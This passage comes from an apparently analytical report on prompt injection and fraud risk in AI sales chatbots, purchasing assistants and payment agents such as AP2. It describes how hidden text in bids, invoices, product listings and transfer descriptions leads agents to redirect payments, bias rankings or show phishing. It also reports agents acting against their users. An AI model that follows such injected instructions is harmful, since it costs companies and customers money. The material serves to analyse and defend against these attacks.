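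A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a user who challenged a chatbot's answer about a university campus. The chatbot offered to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and it was. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system cannot express a legal intention and that its output was not a binding offer from the company. It also gave weight to the developer's warnings about errors. Helms and colleagues agree that a chatbot has no legal capacity, but think its owner may still be bound. The facts may matter more than the legal theory, because an airline's support chatbot explaining the airline's fares looks much more like a company spokesman than a general chatbot betting on its own accuracy does.

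Disclaimers could help a seller, especially if customers must acknowledge before the chat that the chatbot cannot make contracts. They also make the chatbot less useful, because customers who have to confirm every answer with a person could ask that person directly. Hinojosa argues that courts should not let standard disclaimers defeat a customer's reasonable reliance, because the business chose the chatbot and is better placed to prevent mistakes.

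Consumer regulators can also act. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Katie Hass of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection warns businesses that "the chatbot did it" will not excuse deceptive practices. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on consumer law and AI agents in March 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists processing refunds among the tasks businesses now give such agents.

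### Customers who manipulate the chatbot

Deliberate manipulation usually weakens a customer's claim greatly, because most of these rules protect reasonable beliefs. Helms and colleagues see almost no chance that a court would enforce the one-dollar Tahoe deal. Bakke had told the chatbot to agree with everything, so he could hardly have believed its agreement reflected the dealership's wishes. A misrepresentation claim would fail too, because he did not rely on the answer and lost nothing by it. If he had simply offered the list price, Helms and colleagues think there might have been a contract, depending on how the dealership had presented the chatbot.

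The British customer's claim was stronger than Bakke's, but probably still weak. Some shops sell stock at 80% off, and the chatbot was the shop's official assistant. However, the customer had spent an hour getting the chatbot to produce the discount, and the checkout had refused the code. The customer could argue that taking a deposit suggests a sale exists, but the software that took it had not accepted the discounted price. Hinojosa, who generally wants businesses to answer for their chatbots' promises, considers this case more straightforward because of what the customer did.

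Persuasion is not wrong in itself, though. A customer who flatters a human salesperson for an hour and gets 10% off has a valid bargain if the salesperson may give 10%. It is hard to see why the same flattery should cancel the discount if the seller has authorised a chatbot to negotiate within that limit. Lying about one's identity is different. Fraser's 7% discount on the Trax was a believable price, but he got it by posing as a manager who had approved it, knowing that no manager had.

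To rely on this distinction, a seller has to prove what happened. Helms and colleagues warn that a business that presents its chatbot as a way to make contracts may still be bound when the chatbot malfunctions, unless the customer could reasonably have noticed. An order for a Trax at $17,300 does not look like a malfunction, so the seller would need the full conversation to show that the customer had played both parts.

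The defence also works only against the person who manipulated the chatbot. Suppose an attacker gets a chatbot to issue a valid 40% code and posts it on a bargain-hunting site, where 200 shoppers find it. Those shoppers have deceived nobody, and 40% off is an ordinary sale price. The same problem arises if an attacker hides text in a product review that makes the shop's chatbot tell other customers that returns are free for a year. Those customers would be in much the same position as Moffatt. The shop could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that a criminal was to blame, but the customers would have done nothing wrong.

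## Purchasing assistants: hidden instructions in bids and invoices

Purchasing staff spend much of their time reading bids, quotes, contracts and invoices from outsiders who want the company's money. If they use an AI assistant to read these documents, each one becomes a possible route for indirect injection. The attacker only has to send a document, whereas a customer who manipulates a sales chatbot has to hold a conversation with it, and the seller can read the log afterwards.

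### From the request for bids to the payment

A company that needs a large order of packaging might ask for bids from several suppliers, choose one and send it a purchase order. The supplier delivers the goods and sends an invoice. Accounts payable, the department that pays the bills, then compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, a check accountants call three-way matching. If the three agree, the company pays.

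| Step | What an assistant reads | Who wrote it | What a hidden instruction could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for bids | Staff requests, product pages, brochures | Staff and possible suppliers | The requirements, so that they suit one supplier |
| Choice of supplier | Bids, references, online reviews | Bidders, and anyone who can post a review | The ranking of the bids |
| Order | The quote and the supplier's standard terms | The chosen supplier | The contract terms or the quantity |
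| Invoice | The invoice and its covering email | The supplier, or somebody posing as the supplier | The amount, the due date or the bank details |
| Matching | The invoice, order and delivery note | The supplier, the carrier and staff | The decision to send a case for review |
| Payment | The approved invoice, the supplier record and recent emails | Staff, the supplier, or somebody posing as either | The recipient, the amount or the date |

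An attack on the choice of supplier can cause a loss without any theft. Suppose one supplier bids £36,000 for the packaging and another bids £40,000, and the second bid contains hidden text that makes the assistant rank it first. If the company accepts the higher bid, it overpays by £4,000, minus the value of any better quality. The goods arrive and the invoice is correct, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate, and the overpayment might never appear in the company's loss figures.

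A bidder can also lie openly, by claiming a certificate it does not have. The buyer can see that claim, check it and hold the bidder to it, but cannot see a hidden instruction. But a bidder who hides instructions has more to lose than an anonymous fraudster, because the hidden text stays in a file with the bidder's name on it.

Some people have taken that risk to get a favourable reading. Search Engine Journal describes academic preprints, found in July 2025, with hidden text telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews, and a filing with tiny white type throughout that told any AI model to agree with the document. A bid is similar, since its author wants a good verdict from a reader who has many others to review. These examples are evidence that people will try hidden instructions, but they don't indicate how often the instructions would change a ranking.

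A change to the order may be harder to catch than a change to the invoice. If a manager wants 800 cartons and hidden text in the quote makes the assistant order 8,000, the supplier can deliver 8,000 and bill for 8,000. Three-way matching checks the invoice against the order and the delivery record, so it would not catch the error because all three show 8,000. Similarly, if the assistant's summary of a long contract leaves out an automatic renewal, a manager who relies on the summary will still have signed a contract that includes it.

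An assistant that finds a mismatch at the matching step would normally pass the case to a person. Hidden text can target that decision, so an attacker may not need to change any figures. Criminals already do something similar to email filters. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text telling an AI scanner to rate the email harmless. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that such attempts made up almost all the prompt injection that their employer, the email security company Sublime Security, was seeing in real attacks. Filtering email and matching invoices are different jobs, but in both the attacker benefits if no person checks.

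### A £40,000 invoice in three designs

Suppose a company owes Hartley Paper £40,000 for packaging it has received. An attacker has broken into Hartley's email account and sends the real invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a new bank account. The visible page still shows Hartley's usual account.

The supplier, the goods and the amount are all genuine, so three-way matching shows no discrepancy. A purchase order usually lists items, quantities and prices but not the supplier's bank account. The risk to the £40,000 depends mostly on what the assistant can do after it reads the invoice.

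In the first design, the assistant only summarises incoming invoices. If its model follows the hidden text, the summary will include new bank details for Hartley. No money has moved, and a clerk who opens the invoice will see the old account number and have good reason to telephone Hartley. But a clerk who reads only the summary will see a routine note in the company's own software, with no sign that it came from invisible text. Clerks who no longer open the invoices save the most time with the assistant, but they are also the easiest to deceive.

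In the second design, the assistant prepares the payment and a person releases it. If the payment form takes the account number from the company's supplier record, the hidden text cannot redirect the money. If the assistant fills in the number itself, the person sees the right supplier, the right amount and an account number they are unlikely to recognize, and the payment may be one of sixty in a batch. The person's approval is a much better safeguard if ordinary software has marked the account as new. The assistant should not produce that warning, because the hidden text could also make it leave the warning out.

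In the third design, the assistant can change the supplier record and pay. The injected text can then lead to two tool calls:

`update_supplier(name = "Hartley Paper", account = "ending 8820")`

`pay(recipient = "Hartley Paper", amount = 40000.00)`

The second call is what the company would want, with a real supplier and the correct sum, and the payment software sends the money to the account on record. A rule that only allows payments to recorded accounts would not stop this payment, because the first call has already changed the record.

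The changed record also affects later invoices, even if they are clean. If Hartley bills £40,000 every month and takes six weeks to ask about the first missing payment, the company may by then have sent the attacker £80,000. In the second design, a wrong account number affects only one payment unless somebody also saves the new number.

The company usually finds out when Hartley asks for its money. By then it has paid £40,000 to the attacker and probably still owes Hartley the same amount, though who finally bears the loss is a separate legal question. The extra cost is £40,000, because the company always had to pay Hartley once.

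The company may recover some of the money. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks and other financial firms, reports that business accounts lost £28.0 million to ordinary scams of this type in 2025 and got back £10.6 million, or about 38%. At that rate the company would recover about £15,000 and lose about £25,000, plus the cost of sorting it out. The rate is an average across all the money lost, so any one company could recover everything or nothing.

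### The campaign of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed criminals adding hidden instructions to a real invoice fraud campaign. It published its report, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, on 26 October and lists it on its page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign in detail.

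The visible part of the emails was ordinary fraud. They carried invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as chief executives or co-founders of the target company, and most of the recipients were its financial controllers, who oversee its accounts. A made-up chain of earlier replies suggested that the purchase was already under discussion. The emails also pressed the controller to hurry by offering a 10% discount, worth about $8,800, that was about to expire.

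The criminals hid a second message for software by making the text invisible on the page and writing it in special characters that email programs do not display but some models can read. In it, they told an AI agent to forward the email, with the invoice attached, to what looked like an accounts payable address at the target company. They did not ask the agent to pay anything or change any bank details.

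An email that an agent forwards from a controller's mailbox normally arrives under the controller's name. The accounts payable staff would receive an $88,000 invoice from a senior colleague instead of a stranger, and might take it as approved. This is the confused deputy problem that David C describes, since the agent can send email as the controller and the outsider cannot. An agent with this power falls somewhere between the first two designs above. It cannot prepare a payment, but it can make a fraudulent invoice more convincing to the person who does. A company might let an agent forward email without much thought, because forwarding sounds fairly harmless.

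Sublime tested the email on several models. According to Trent, some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent reports no model forwarding an email, but does not say whether the models had a tool for forwarding, so the tests are weak evidence that a working agent would have refused.

Trent mentions no company that paid and gives no figure for losses. On that evidence, the campaign was a threat event. If a company did pay, an investigator would still have to work out whether the hidden text played any part, because the visible invoice alone could have deceived the controller.

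The campaign still differs from what Scholten and Filar described in June. Attackers wrote the earlier hidden text mostly to get an email past a filter, but they wrote this text to make an agent do something. Sublime Security calls the earlier kind "indirect" injection and the newer kind "direct". By the usual definitions both are indirect, because the attacker hides the text in an email that the software reads.

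Sublime sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial reason to publicise them. But Barracuda, another security company, also found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

How common these attacks become will depend partly on how many companies have agents worth attacking. Trent writes that organisations are rapidly connecting agents to their mailboxes, but gives no numbers. Trent considers attacks on these agents experimental for now, but expects them to grow as companies give the agents more power to act.

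### Business email compromise with a new reader

The visible half of the October campaign was business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses by email as a colleague, an executive or a supplier and asks for money. The criminal may imitate an email address or break into a real account. UK Finance counts two forms of this fraud separately. In an invoice or mandate scam, the victim means to pay a genuine bill, but the criminal persuades them to send the money to a different account. In CEO fraud, the criminal poses as the chief executive or another senior person and demands an urgent payment.

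Official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and from UK Finance, which collects confirmed cases from its members.

| Fraud in 2025 | Cases | Amount lost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise (FBI) | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Invoice and mandate scams, business accounts (UK Finance) | 1,217 | £28.0 million | £23,000 |
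| CEO fraud, all accounts (UK Finance) | 197 | £5.6 million | £28,000 |

The American losses rose by 10% from $2.77 billion in 2024, and only investment fraud cost more. CyberScoop reports that most of the money went by wire transfer. British losses to invoice and mandate scams across all accounts fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, and losses to CEO fraud fell by more than half in the last year. UK Finance credits investment in prevention and better customer awareness. The American and British figures are not directly comparable, because the FBI counts what people report to it and UK Finance counts only cases in which a customer lost money.

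None of these figures measures the cost of prompt injection. The FBI links 135 of the business email complaints, with losses of $30.3 million, to AI, but it describes criminals using AI themselves, for example to write a convincing email from a chief executive or to clone a voice. Neither the FBI nor UK Finance has a fraud category for payments that an AI assistant made or prepared after reading hidden text. UK Finance's definition of an invoice scam requires the criminal to "convince the victim", which fits poorly when no person looked at the payment.

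Criminals can already reach many people without hidden text. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in which the senders posed as the chief executives of the companies they targeted. They asked accounts payable staff to pay nearly $50,000, and attached a false invoice and a forwarded conversation with the software company ServiceNow. Microsoft found signs that the senders had used AI to write the emails. About 88% of the targets were American, according to *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026). If one email in 100,000 had worked, the senders would have collected about $500,000.

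Impersonating an executive, inventing a conversation and requesting a large payment are all old tactics, and criminals already use AI to help write these messages. The biggest change when software reads the email is that the person responsible for the payment may never see the message that caused it. Companies train staff to be suspicious of urgent requests and changes of bank account, but this training does not help when the text never appears on their screens. A criminal can also use the same email to target both a person and an agent, and needs to deceive only one of them.

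Many companies may also use the same model, so an attacker could buy access to it, test different wordings in private and send the one that works best. Sublime's mixed results suggest that one wording will not work on every model, and a company's own instructions and tools will also make some difference. Even so, an attack that works at one company may be much easier to repeat at others than a story that deceives one clerk.

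An agent may also pay faster, which matters because banks can sometimes freeze stolen money if they hear about it in time. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 cases of fraud of all kinds, in which criminals tried to take $1.16 billion, and got $679 million (58%) frozen. The rate for all fraud is probably lower, because these figures cover only cases that reached the team. If an agent pays on a Friday night and nobody checks the account until Monday, the criminal has the weekend to move the money.

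A criminal can copy a supplier's name, logo and writing style, but whether a person or a chatbot reads the invoice, the money has to go to an account the criminal can use. In March 2025 a homebuyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and an FBI team arranged for the bank to freeze it. A month later a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank issued a recall.

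Companies can use account numbers in the same way before they pay. PYMNTS's *AI Made B2B Fraud Cheap and Trust Expensive* (2026) points out that attackers can expand cheaply, while finance teams cannot expand manual checks as fast. A clerk with 300 invoices a month will not telephone every supplier. An ordinary program can compare all 300 account numbers with the ones the company paid last time, and hidden text cannot stop the comparison as long as the assistant cannot edit the stored numbers.

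## Payment agents: how a correctly signed payment can still be wrong

A company can compare the account number on an invoice with the one it paid last month, but a shopping agent often buys from sellers its user has never paid before. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for digitally signing agents' purchases, partly to deal with this. The signatures can prove that a user authorised a particular payment to a particular shop, but not that the agent had a good reason for choosing the product.

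AP2 was announced on 16 September 2025, according to its website. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards. PYMNTS reports that one of the alliance's working groups is now developing it further.

Consumers can already use AP2. In November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Google's Gemini assistant would carry out tasks free of charge in six countries. Its purchases use AP2, and users can set a hard spending cap, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). In one example, Gemini compared phone chargers, found a discount code and paid through Google Pay. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) lists the card payments among the features for American users.

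### From request to settlement

Suppose a user asks for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent searches several shops, and each shop returns product names, prices and descriptions. The agent's language model reads them and picks a pair. AP2 leaves the search and the choice to the agent's developer and starts its checks at checkout.

The shop sends the agent a signed checkout with the goods and the price. The agent then prepares two mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised it to buy or pay. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the Checkout Mandate covers the goods and the Payment Mandate covers the money. An earlier version had separate mandates for the user's intent, the cart and the payment, and security researchers still use those names. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, shows the purchase to the user and collects the signature.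 The surface must run on ordinary software without a language model, so that injected text cannot make it display one price while the user signs for another.

The agent sends the signed Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet, which checks it and releases a payment token. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it created, and its payment processor collects the money. With some payment methods the user's side sends the money instead, and the shop confirms that it has arrived.

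A user can also authorise a purchase in advance. Google's example is an agent that buys limited tickets the moment they go on sale. The user signs an "open" mandate with constraints, such as a list of permitted shops and a maximum price. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own key. The shop and the credential provider then check the purchase against the constraints.

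### What the signatures prove

Software signs a mandate by combining the mandate's text with a secret key in a mathematical function. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the text has changed since signing. The Payment Mandate also contains a fingerprint of the checkout, so a thief cannot attach the mandate to a different purchase.

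This helps in a dispute because each party can show what it received and approved. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes what can happen without a chain of evidence. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have accepted a login token that the user approved weeks earlier. Under AP2, the retailer should also have asked for a Checkout Mandate, which this user never signed.

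AP2 offers much less protection when the agent misunderstands the task or is misled by an attack before anyone signs. The agent writes the contents of both mandates, so the same model that read the shops' descriptions also drafts what the user approves. A user who sees a $140 pair of shoes on the confirmation screen can reject it, but the screen does not have to show the $90 pair that the agent passed over.

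AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on constraints to limit the damage. Suppose a user signs an open mandate for one pair of shoes at up to $150, when a suitable pair costs $90. An attacker who gets the agent to buy an equivalent pair for $149 costs the user $59. If the shoes are worthless, the user loses the full $149, but the limit is meant to keep the attacker from emptying the account.

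That limit holds only if the agent uses the mandate once. AP2 therefore forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The designers also want developers to protect these receipts from the agent's language model, since a deceived model might otherwise treat a successful payment as a failed one and pay again.

### Three effects on a payment

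Injected text can switch the agent's action, alter the recipient or amount, or bias the choice of product.

| Effect | Example | How somebody might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the action | An agent with instructions to compare shoes buys a pair | The shop requires a signed mandate and refuses the order |
| Altering the recipient or amount | The payment goes to the attacker's account, or the cart costs $50 more than the listing | Software enforces a list of payees and a maximum price, or the user notices the change before signing |
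| Biasing the choice | The agent recommends a $140 pair when a $90 pair would do | The user happens to know about the cheaper pair |

Researchers have paid most attention to attacks that take over what a system does. Of the 37 attack papers Wang and colleagues surveyed, 30 studied attacks meant to corrupt a system's behaviour or output, mostly by hijacking its goal or actions. Only one studied tampering with a search ranking, though several studied tampering with scores.

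A biased choice usually costs the user less than a diverted payment, but it may tempt attackers more. The seller can take the money through a normal business account and, like the supplier that hid text in its bid, may never face an investigation.

### The "Whispers of Wealth" tests

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether injected text could influence purchases under AP2. They built a system of four agents to act as the shopper, shop, payment processor and credential provider. All four ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every trial used the same request for outdoor basketball shoes, and the customer data was synthetic.

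In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, the agent never put an unsuitable product first. Debi and colleagues then hid an instruction in one product's description, and the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences, for example on brand. In the other four the product partly fitted the request, so it is harder to tell how much the attack contributed. The mandates remained valid in every case because the attack changed the ranking before anybody signed.

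They also tested a direct injection in which a malicious user asked for other customers' stored details. The system exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more. In one failure, it accepted a new identity from the user without checking it, much as the Watsonville chatbot accepted anyone who claimed to be a manager.

Ten trials are too few to estimate either rate precisely. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 72% to 100% for the ranking attack and from about 6% to 51% for the data exposure. Debi and colleagues measured rankings rather than purchases. In their set-up, the user had to approve the cart and might have refused if they wanted a different brand.

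In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran larger tests on Google's unmodified sample code for AP2. In their tests, a dishonest seller carried out all the attacks through product descriptions, and the user had no part in them.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sellers' text made the agent request another customer's payment methods in 45 of 50 trials. AP2's mandates could not prevent this, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart to sign. The agent also put a wrong item, price or total into the signed cart in 28 of 50 trials. Both results reflect a persistent attacker, because Louck and colleagues had reworded their attacks twice to make them more effective. Over those revisions, the success rate for the lookup rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%.

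The third attack contained no instruction. The seller claimed, for example, that the cheaper of two products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommended the more expensive product in 66 of 90 trials. This is a borderline case of prompt injection and resembles ordinary false advertising. But a model that has learned to ignore instructions in product descriptions has none to ignore here, and every detail in the resulting cart matches the listing.

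Across 17 Google models, the false claim worked in 23% to 73% of trials. It worked in 41% of trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the seller or suggest a third product. A model can evidently learn to verify a seller's claims.

Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page with a similar claim, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. The assistant only made recommendations and did not buy anything. The figures may also not apply to Gemini's new task feature, which runs on a later model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Newsroom America.

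AP2's constraints would have stopped some of the other attacks. Louck and colleagues applied them afterwards to carts that various models had produced under attack. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 payments to the wrong recipient, and a price limit rejected all 534 inflated prices. The price limit accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, because the total had not changed. However, Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the constraints empty, so a developer who copies it gets no such protection without adding some. (Louck and colleagues propose a further defence that ties each cart to the listing the user saw.)

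### Flaws that a better model would not fix

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) reports 33 "structural vulnerabilities", or weaknesses that do not depend on the agent's model, across three platforms. Fourteen are in AP2's sample code; eleven are in CoralOS, a server that coordinates teams of agents; and eight are in Fetch.ai's uAgents, a toolkit for agents that find and message each other.

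One of the CoralOS flaws lets an attacker redirect a payment. When CoralOS hires an agent from another company's server, it requests a payment address from that server. It then passes the address to an escrow, which holds the payment for the named recipient, without checking who owns the address. A malicious server can therefore supply the attacker's address. The money goes to the wrong recipient, as it would if an agent followed a hidden instruction in an invoice, but this is not prompt injection because no language model needs to read anything.

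Louck also combined three flaws into one attack. A rogue marketplace supplied a payment service whose description contained injected text. When CoralOS started that service, a secret key for its session appeared in the server's logs within 138 milliseconds, and anyone who could read the logs could use it to take over the session. A rogue server then supplied the attacker's payment address. The full attack worked in one run, but a real attacker would need access to the logs and control of either the marketplace or its internet traffic.

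In a separate test, Louck measured how often models would follow injected text telling them to use the attacker's address, running 180 trials on each of eight models. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the address every time, Mistral Large in 99% of trials, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never used it. Haiku is a small, cheap model, so size and price do not explain the difference.

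Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score is less reassuring given the later study, in which the same model recommended the more expensive product in 62% of trials after reading a false claim about stock. A company that tests its agent only against diverted payments could easily miss that the agent's product choices can be biased.

The AP2 findings need caution, despite the total of 33, because Louck based nearly all of them on reading the sample code and confirmed only one against a running server. Three occur only in the Python version, and Louck attributes another three to gaps in AP2's specification. The remaining eight include a flaw that lets two simultaneous requests spend the same payment token. In tests with two copies of the software running at once, double spending occurred in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the delay between checking the token and marking it as spent. A flaw like this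 would undermine a spending limit that assumes each authorisation works only once.

No money moved in any of the experiments. The test of redirected settlement ended when CoralOS accepted the attacker's address, and Louck did not complete a transfer, even in test currency. Google's reward programme for open-source flaws declined the AP2 reports. It accepted the later report from Louck and colleagues, on looking up other customers' payment methods, as a bug of moderate severity.

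### A two-cent transfer at bunq

An assistant can contribute to a loss even if it has no permission to make payments. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack on the AI assistant of bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The details that follow come from that article. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, the security firm that tested the assistant and sells protection against such attacks.

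The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account and put a prompt injection in the transfer description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, the bank's software fetched the description along with the rest of the list. The assistant then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

The phishing message appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions. Phishing normally arrives by email or text, where a careful customer may distrust it. Bunq already had filters for injected text, but the testers had worded the description to resemble ordinary payment data. Vissers and Van hamme report that the bank's later changes fixed the problem.

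Any financial loss would come through the deceived customer. If the customer gave away their login details, the attacker might be able to log in and make payments that looked genuine to the bank. The demonstration stopped before that point, and Vissers and Van hamme do not report how often the attack worked or how many customers might have believed the message. To estimate susceptibility, an analyst would have to multiply four probabilities: that a customer asks the assistant about recent transactions, that the model follows the injected text, that the customer complies, and that the attacker can then get money out.

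Even an attack with a low success rate could be worthwhile, because a thousand transfers of €0.02 cost only €20 plus any fees. The attacker would still need a thousand customers' account numbers and an account to send the money from, and that account could help the bank identify the attacker.

### Fast and irreversible settlement

The way a payment settles affects how much of it the user can recover. If an agent mistakenly sends $1,000 to an attacker and the user recovers 80%, the loss is $200 plus the cost of responding. If the user recovers nothing, the same attack and mistake cause a loss of $1,000 plus that cost.

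Users have a reasonable chance of recovering money from a card payment because card companies have dispute procedures. Gemini's AP2 purchases keep the card's purchase protections, according to Newsroom America.

AP2 also supports real-time bank transfers and stablecoins (digital tokens with a price tied to an ordinary currency), according to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026). A bank transfer that arrives within seconds leaves the sender's bank little time to freeze the money. With a stablecoin payment, there is no card company to reverse the charge. Some issuers can freeze tokens, but otherwise the user may depend on the recipient to send them back.

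Speed and irreversibility cause different problems. A slow payment may be impossible to reverse once it settles, but the user has time to cancel it first. With a fast payment, the money could be gone before anyone requests a reversal, even if one is possible in principle. An agent can make both problems worse by paying repeatedly. Suppose a deceived agent sends $200 every ten minutes and its user notices after three hours, when it has made 18 payments worth $3,600. The user may be able to cancel all of them if they settle overnight, but loses the full amount if they settle at once and nobody can reverse them.

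A right to reverse a payment also helps only if someone uses it, and a user who paid $140 for a decent pair of shoes has no obvious reason to dispute the charge.

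## How often attacks succeed and what has been lost

In tests, the best models now resist at least nine in ten indirect prompt injection attacks, while some cheaper or older models fail against half or more. There is much less evidence of money stolen this way, only a few cases, mostly in cryptocurrency. Nobody can count the shoppers who overpaid because of an injection, for example by buying $140 shoes when a $90 pair would have done.

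### The newest models

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). About one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks therefore succeeded.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of about 0.05% and 3.77% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tests were comparable, about 80% fewer direct attacks succeeded against the newer model, but only 24% fewer indirect ones. The smaller reduction is a problem for purchasing and payment work, where an attack is more likely to arrive indirectly, in an invoice, than directly, in the user's request.

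PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models from many developers on the same attacks. PromptArmor, a security company, takes realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks based on real methods that its staff have found. The attacks try to make an agent leak data, spread ransomware or change a system without permission. The results for some of the models are:

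| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

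The ranges for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, so the test does not show which is safer. The gaps further down the table matter more to a company that chooses its model by price. Newer versions are not always safer. The attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3, well below the rate for the newer K3.1 Pro.

Indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests, while PromptArmor's attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time. Both figures can be right, because a success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the model. PromptArmor sells security and advertises how well its attacks work on leading models, so it has good reason to choose attacks that are hard to resist, as do criminals. But PromptArmor's attacks are not payment fraud, so a company cannot use their success rates directly to measure how susceptible a payment agent is.

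### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests. The security firm Gray Swan tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, with strong attacks. The middle column below shows the results, as reported by The Decoder. The right-hand column shows what the results would be if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

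| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured success rate stays close to the rate expected from independent attempts for the first ten attempts, then falls far below it, probably because some test situations are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, so most later attempts are made in situations that the model handles well. Repeated attempts still raised the attacker's chance of success from about one in twenty to nearly two in three.

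VentureBeat reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without the safeguards. A company that wants an agent to pay bills through a web browser would learn very little from the coding result.

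Safeguards made a bigger difference in a test of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. According to VentureBeat, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% in the same test. Opus 4.6 was tested differently, so the 31.5% does not mean that Opus 4.8 was weaker. A buyer comparing models needs to know which test produced each figure, how many attempts it allowed and whether the safeguards were on.

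How many attempts an attacker can make also depends on the business. A public sales chatbot may accept messages from the same visitor for hours, as the Watsonville chatbot did. Repeated attempts are harder for an attacker who emails invoices, because a failed attempt may alert a clerk and the attacker may get no reply to learn from. At GPT-6 Sol's success rate of 2.87%, 24 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success.

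### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Some tests use a fixed set of known attacks. A developer can train a model to resist those and similar attacks, which will raise its score even if a new method would still work. In an adaptive test, the attacker can study the defence and change the attack, as a criminal could. VentureBeat criticises OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 because its only prompt injection results were for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

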